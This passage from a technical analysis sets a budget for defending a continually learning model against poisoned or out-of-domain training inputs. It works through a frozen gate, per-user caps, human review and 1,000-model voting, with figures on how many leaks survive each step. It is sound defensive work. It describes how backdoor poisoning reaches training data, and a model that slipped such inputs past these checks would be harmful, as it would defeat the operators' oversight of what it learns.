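Models can also train on overlapping random samples. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, combine such sampling with random noise in the inputs and labels, and derive guarantees against attackers who can alter a limited number of examples by a limited amount. The noise helps against slightly altered inputs, but a leak is an entirely different input, so protection against leaks has to come from the sampling. If each model trains on 10,000 of the strict gate's accepted inputs, about 90% of the models receive no leak. With the benchmark-like gate, practically every model receives at least one, and even samples of 100 inputs contain a leak 47% of the time.

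If a continual learner uses voting, a leak must also not affect which inputs the other models train on. Fixed datasets meet this requirement automatically, but a continual learner needs a frozen gate. Even then, a leak can affect the other models' training inputs if people respond to the group's answers and the models train on those responses.

### A combined budget

The table combines these limits for the running example. The last column gives the assumption behind each step.

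| Limit | Setting | Expected leaks left | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 million inputs, 1% out-of-domain | 100,000 | The base rate doesn't rise |
| Gate | Frozen, β = 0.1%, a = 95% | 100 | Future outsiders resemble those used to measure β |
| Cap | 1 million accepted inputs at random, at most 10 per user | 10.6 | Heavy and light users have the same share of leaks |
| Second check | Holds 5% of the million for human review | 5.8 | Half the leaks are in common blind spots, the check catches 90% of the rest, and reviewers recognise every leak they see |
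| Influence | 1,000 models, each trained on a separate part | 5.8, each changing at most one vote | The starting model is clean, and no leak affects the other models' data |

The second check sends 50,000 inputs to reviewers, which takes 139 hours. Reviewing a random 1% of the other 950,000 inputs to watch for failures takes another 26 hours. The learner goes without 89% of the in-domain inputs that the gate accepts, and every prediction requires 1,000 models.

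If leaks are independent, there is a 96% chance that no more than 10 remain. Any prediction with a lead of at least 21 votes out of 1,000 is then the same as it would have been without them. The influence limit can still protect predictions if the gate has a blind spot that lets in 1,000 more outsiders and the second check misses them all. The cap would reduce these to about 106, and a lead of around 260 votes would be enough to guarantee that a prediction was unchanged. With the benchmark-like gate, about 3,500 leaks would remain after the second check. About 97% of the models would have trained on at least one, so voting could not guarantee that any prediction was unchanged.

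An operator who distrusts the assumed β can use the random review instead. If the 9,500 randomly chosen inputs contain no leak, then by the rule of three the 950,000 contain at most about 300, with 95% confidence. A prediction then needs a lead of 601 votes, which it is sure to have if at least 801 of the 1,000 models agree on it. This bound doesn't depend on the gate's measured error rate or on the second check, but it relies heavily on the reviewers to recognise leaks. If they recognised only half the leaks they saw, the bound would double to 600, which is more than the 499 that even a unanimous vote of 1,000 models can tolerate.
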